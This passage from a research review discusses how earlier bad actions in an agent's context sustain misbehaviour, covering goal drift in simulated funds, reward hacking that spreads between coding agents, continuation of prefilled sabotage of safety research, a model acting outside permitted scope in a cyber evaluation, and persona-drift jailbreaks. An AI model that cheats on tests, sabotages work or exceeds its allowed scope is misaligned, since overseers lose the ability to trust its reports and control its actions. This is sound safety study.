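Because the task and the number of turns stayed the same, a fixed disposition cannot explain the difference. Verbatim copying is also unlikely, since each turn calls for a new total. The model seems to pick up something more general, such as that answers in this conversation are often wrong. Sinha and colleagues compare this to a drift toward a personality that makes errors, but loose pattern-matching could produce the same result.

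Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the task rather than produce the most likely continuation of the context. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and their new reasoning did not refer back to previous answers.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in published records of failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks). They judged these cases by hand from descriptions of repeated mistakes, so some may be errors the agent would have repeated even without its history in context.

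### Goal drift and its inheritance

Goal drift is an agent's departure from its assigned goal over a long task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies it in a simulated investment fund. In one setting, the agent's main goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies it held, but its instructions told it to maximise profit first. After up to 64 steps of pursuing profit, it had to notice that this phase was over, sell the polluting stocks and buy cleaner ones.

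One drift score compares the agent's purchases with those in a run without a profit phase or outside pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into clean stocks in that run and 60% after the profit phase, the score is 0.2. Another score measures its failure to sell the old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, though it sometimes kept a few of the old stocks. Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell than by buying.

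Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with other histories. A single user message of the same length that repeated one token caused much less drift in nearly every case, so distance from the original instruction explains little of the drift.

In another test, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had written, and its tool results, with meaningless text. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, which supports the pattern-matching explanation. However, an agent that copies such replies cannot call its trading tools, and this counts as drift in the score. The test therefore shows that agents copy the form of earlier replies, but it does not show that they adopt the goal behind them. Models that drifted more in the original setting tended to drift more here too, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The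 researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

They also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phase, and Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks when it continued GPT-4o mini's. A large gap between the models remained, so drift seems to depend on the model as well as the history, though most of the individual differences were not significant.

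Newer models drift less on their own. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise profit while simulated emails and news reports pressed them to favour the environment. Over 30 steps, seven newer models showed almost no drift. The researchers then gave each model a prefilled trajectory, a record of earlier steps that the model reads as its own. These steps came from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted from the profit goal.

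Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been robust when run alone, generally drifted further after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal. All of these runs began from the same GPT-4o mini trajectory, so other trajectories might give different results.

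Some of the inherited drift lies in the portfolio, not in the text. Menon and colleagues compute drift as

0.5 − 0.5 · (aligned investments − misaligned investments)/(total budget).

When the agent has invested everything, this score equals the misaligned share of its investments. Suppose a model takes over a fund that has put 30 equal quarterly budgets into the wrong stocks. If it invests the next ten correctly but sells nothing, its score is still 30/40, or 0.75. In a version where the goal changed partway through, many models similarly bought the right stocks but kept the wrong ones. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the profit goal only when the instructions made clear that existing holdings counted as part of the budget. To measure the effect of the transcript alone, researchers could give a model the same portfolio with a neutral history.

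Another experiment was a closer test of a fixation loop because it used each model's own history. After each model had spent 15 steps maximising profit, Menon and colleagues changed the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Sonnet switched to the new goal. The models were not told of the change in a new message, so those that failed to switch may not have noticed it.

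Agents inherited less drift in a simulated emergency room, where they had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues suggest this was because the task was simpler. An agent can also re-sort a queue in one step, whereas correcting a portfolio takes many sales. Drifting here meant treating the sickest patients first, so departing from an assigned goal is not always misbehaviour in the ordinary sense.

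### Cheating that spreads between agents

A loop can involve several agents when they share a record of their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that a correct program could not pass. Vaid instructed them not to write code to fit the test and to report any task they could not complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

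The next table shows how cheating changed with what the agents saw.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record and a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 100% |
| The same cheat, presented as the agent's own earlier attempt | 86% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

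Agents seem to have inferred what the system would allow, and verbatim copying does not fit these results. In the experiment where Vaid checked for copying, every agent that cheated wrote original code. The sentence about acceptance also increased cheating when there was nothing to copy, and agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record labelled it as accepted.

Cheating also did not depend on the model inferring its own character. If it had, the effect would have been stronger when the cheat appeared as the agent's own work, but it was slightly weaker. The record also gave agents a working method for cheating, and showing single agents a cheat as an anonymous piece of code raised the number who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

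The result depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in its context. A model's disposition can therefore determine how strongly it responds to a bad history, as well as how often it misbehaves without one.

Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' work. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents posted no warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depended strongly on the task.

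Similar events have occurred outside such experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes fraudulent mathematical proofs spreading through a library that automatically included every accepted proof. Such cases are harder to interpret because agents that encounter a cheat may already be inclined to use it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility about agents that found exploits on a shared message board, since they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by controlling what the agents saw.

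### Continuing earlier sabotage

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports no unprompted sabotage by any of four Claude models. When the history already contained the start of a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

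The contrast suggests that a bad history can elicit behaviour that the task alone does not. The models might still commit sabotage without that history, but too rarely to detect. If AISI had run each of its 297 scenarios once and seen no sabotage, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. The comparison also does not show whether the models copied the earlier actions or inferred a character from them.

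AISI cautions that these histories are artificial and that models may never encounter them in real use. Tests based on them therefore give less direct evidence of risk than the unprompted tests, though a model could inherit a bad trajectory from another model working on the same project. It is also unclear whether models that continue sabotage are more likely to start it. The full paper, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, reports that the models seldom recognised that they had not written the earlier steps. But all four could distinguish the tests from real use when asked, so their behaviour in the tests may not be typical.

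A newer model has misbehaved without being given a history of sabotage. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. This rate is not comparable with the continuation rates because the tasks and the definition of misbehaviour differ. Earlier misbehaviour cannot explain the first bad action in a run, so the model's disposition and the task must explain it.

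### A single-head account of how output turns bad

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) offer a mathematical explanation of why some responses begin well and then turn harmful or false. They reduce a transformer to a single attention head and represent good output by a vector B, bad output by a vector D and each item in the earlier conversation by a vector Pᵢ. The head forms a weighted average c of everything in the context. At low temperature, the next output is bad if c·D is greater than c·B.

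Suppose the conversation favours good output at first, but B·D is greater than B·B. Each good output then pulls the average toward bad output. The shift occurs after

n* = Σ(Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D)exp(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B)exp(B·B/T)]

good outputs, rounded up to a whole number. T sets how sharply attention concentrates and is separate from the sampling temperature.

For example, let B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and T = 1, and let the conversation contain two items with the vector (0.4, −0.3). Each item contributes 0.11·exp(0.32), or about 0.151, toward good output. Each good output contributes 0.08·exp(0.64), or about 0.152, toward bad output, so the shift to bad output comes after two good outputs. Adding two items at (0.2, 0.2), which lean toward D, makes the shift come after one good output, while adding two at (−0.2, −0.2) delays it until after four. After the shift, bad output reinforces itself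 because D·D is 1.06 and D·B is 0.72.

The formula depends heavily on the lengths of the vectors. If B and D had the same length, B·D could never exceed B·B, and a response that began well would stay good. Transformers rescale activations before they compute attention, which removes much of the difference in length. Their learned weights could create a similar imbalance, but the formula does not include them.

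Johnson and Huo tested 18 combinations of prompts and models, using six models with 124 to 410 million parameters. The formula correctly predicted whether the shift was immediate or delayed in 15 of the 16 combinations that weren't borderline. Across all 18, it was right in 16, only three more than a rule that always predicted an immediate shift.

A later paper by Johnson and Huo (2026), *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, reports that the gap between the competing dot products grew by up to 617 times from the first layer to the second-to-last. They take this as evidence that later layers amplify the mechanism. But activations also tend to get longer in later layers, which would widen the gap even if the model's preference stayed the same. Their picture, which they call "extremely simplified", shows how feedback through attention could turn a good response bad. However,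 a match between the formula and the output does not establish that a single head causes the shift in a real model.

### Limiting persona drift

If a model misbehaves because it has slipped into another character, keeping it close to its usual one should help. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models as they played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average for the models' normal behaviour to get a direction v, the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis measures how closely it resembles its default assistant persona.

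Their method, activation capping, replaces the activations h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where τ is the lowest permitted position on the axis. If v has length one, τ is 5 and the current position is 3, the formula adds 2v and brings the position up to 5. At a position of 7, it changes nothing. Ordinary steering pushes at every step, whereas capping acts only when the model has moved too far from its usual persona.

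Lu and colleagues tested capping on prompts that told models to play a character who would answer harmful questions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, it cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave rates of 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the layers and the value of τ on this kind of prompt, so the benefit may be smaller on other kinds.

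Persona drift is not necessarily a fixation loop. In simulated conversations, models moved away from the assistant persona when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the model's next reply was to that persona, which suggests that users cause much of the drift. The model's earlier replies could still contribute, since users respond to them.

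Capping can work whether the user or the model's own text pushes the model out of its normal range. It may help less with an agent that cheats because it infers from its team's record that cheating is acceptable, since that agent may still be acting as a helpful assistant. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models stayed within their normal range during coding conversations.

### Removing or correcting the bad history

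Remedies that change the history do not depend on which persona the model adopts. Sinha and colleagues found that limiting the context to the most recent turns reduced self-conditioning and kept models accurate for longer. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest value. Asking the models to recheck their answers worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 models early on but used up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes while checking.

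The table shows the share of agents that cheated with and without each removal or correction in Vaid's experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so the starting rates vary.

| Change | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh agent starts a new problem with only the previous agent's notes | 70% | 39% |
| An added line reverses the cheat's acceptance after an audit | 96% | 68% |
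| A note admits that the test is faulty, gpt-5.6-luna | 95% | 81% |
| A note admits that the test is faulty, gpt-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| An honest agent posts a warning about an unlabelled cheat | 64% | 21% |

Agents whose first problem had an empty record cheated on the next one 32% of the time. Starting afresh therefore removed about four-fifths of the increase caused by the earlier cheat. Timing also affected how well warnings worked. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already labelled the cheat as accepted.

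Deleting a bad history can also hide damage that the next agent needs to repair. A model that inherits a portfolio of the wrong stocks needs to know to sell them. Replacing the history with a short summary is therefore probably safer than deleting it entirely, as it is for agents that repeat a failing command.

### Training models to backtrack

A model that can recognise a bad trajectory might correct it without outside help. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments on off-topic answers, restarts were uncommon but nearly always helped when only earlier text kept the model off topic. Training on self-correction did not make restarts more successful under steering.

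These results do not show how well such training would work on harmful behaviour. An off-topic answer clearly doesn't fit the question, but a cheat may pass every test the model can see. An agent can also withdraw a claim in its next sentence, but it may not be able to reverse a trade or recall an email, so training would have to teach it to stop, report what it has done and repair the damage where possible.

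The same need applies to trajectories from other models. GPT-5.1 recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift, and Opus 4.7 had a continuation rate of zero, so some models can resist a bad history. It isn't clear from either result which part of training was responsible.

### Which loop-breaking methods could transfer

Sampling penalties are unlikely to help much because, as with semantic loops, an agent can repeat the same behaviour without repeating the same text. It can buy a different unsuitable stock each quarter or write a new program that cheats in the same way. There is also little evidence that raising the temperature would help, since Sinha and colleagues found that it did not change the decline in accuracy over many turns.

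Removing repeated text from the cache has a closer equivalent for misaligned behaviour, which is to remove or summarise the history that contains it. But misaligned behaviour is harder to detect than repetition. Software can find a repeated sentence by comparing strings, while recognising a cheat requires a hidden test, a reviewer or a probe for the behaviour.

Just as a model can be trained on the token that starts a loop, it could also be trained to choose differently at the first bad action, before the history can reinforce the behaviour. This would require reliable labels for that first action. If the labels missed subtler versions of the behaviour, the model might learn to hide it.

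Switching off copying circuits, such as induction heads or repetition neurons, would test the copying explanation more directly. None of the experiments described here on goal drift, arithmetic errors, cheating and sabotage did this; they changed the context or compared models. Vaid also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations and found that an accepted cheat partly resembled explicit permission to cheat, but the probe measured a representation rather than a copying circuit.

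*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) comes somewhat closer by steering attention heads linked to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. These heads attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue, where the user had disagreed with the model. This shows that a user's disagreement can influence a model's answer through particular heads, but not that the same heads sustain verbatim loops.

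A direct test could use a prefilled trajectory that makes an otherwise reliable open model misbehave. Researchers would switch off the model's repetition neurons or induction heads when it takes over from the prefill, and compare the result with switching off the same number of random components. They would also need to check that the model could still use its tools and follow instructions, because misbehaviour might fall only because the model had stopped working.
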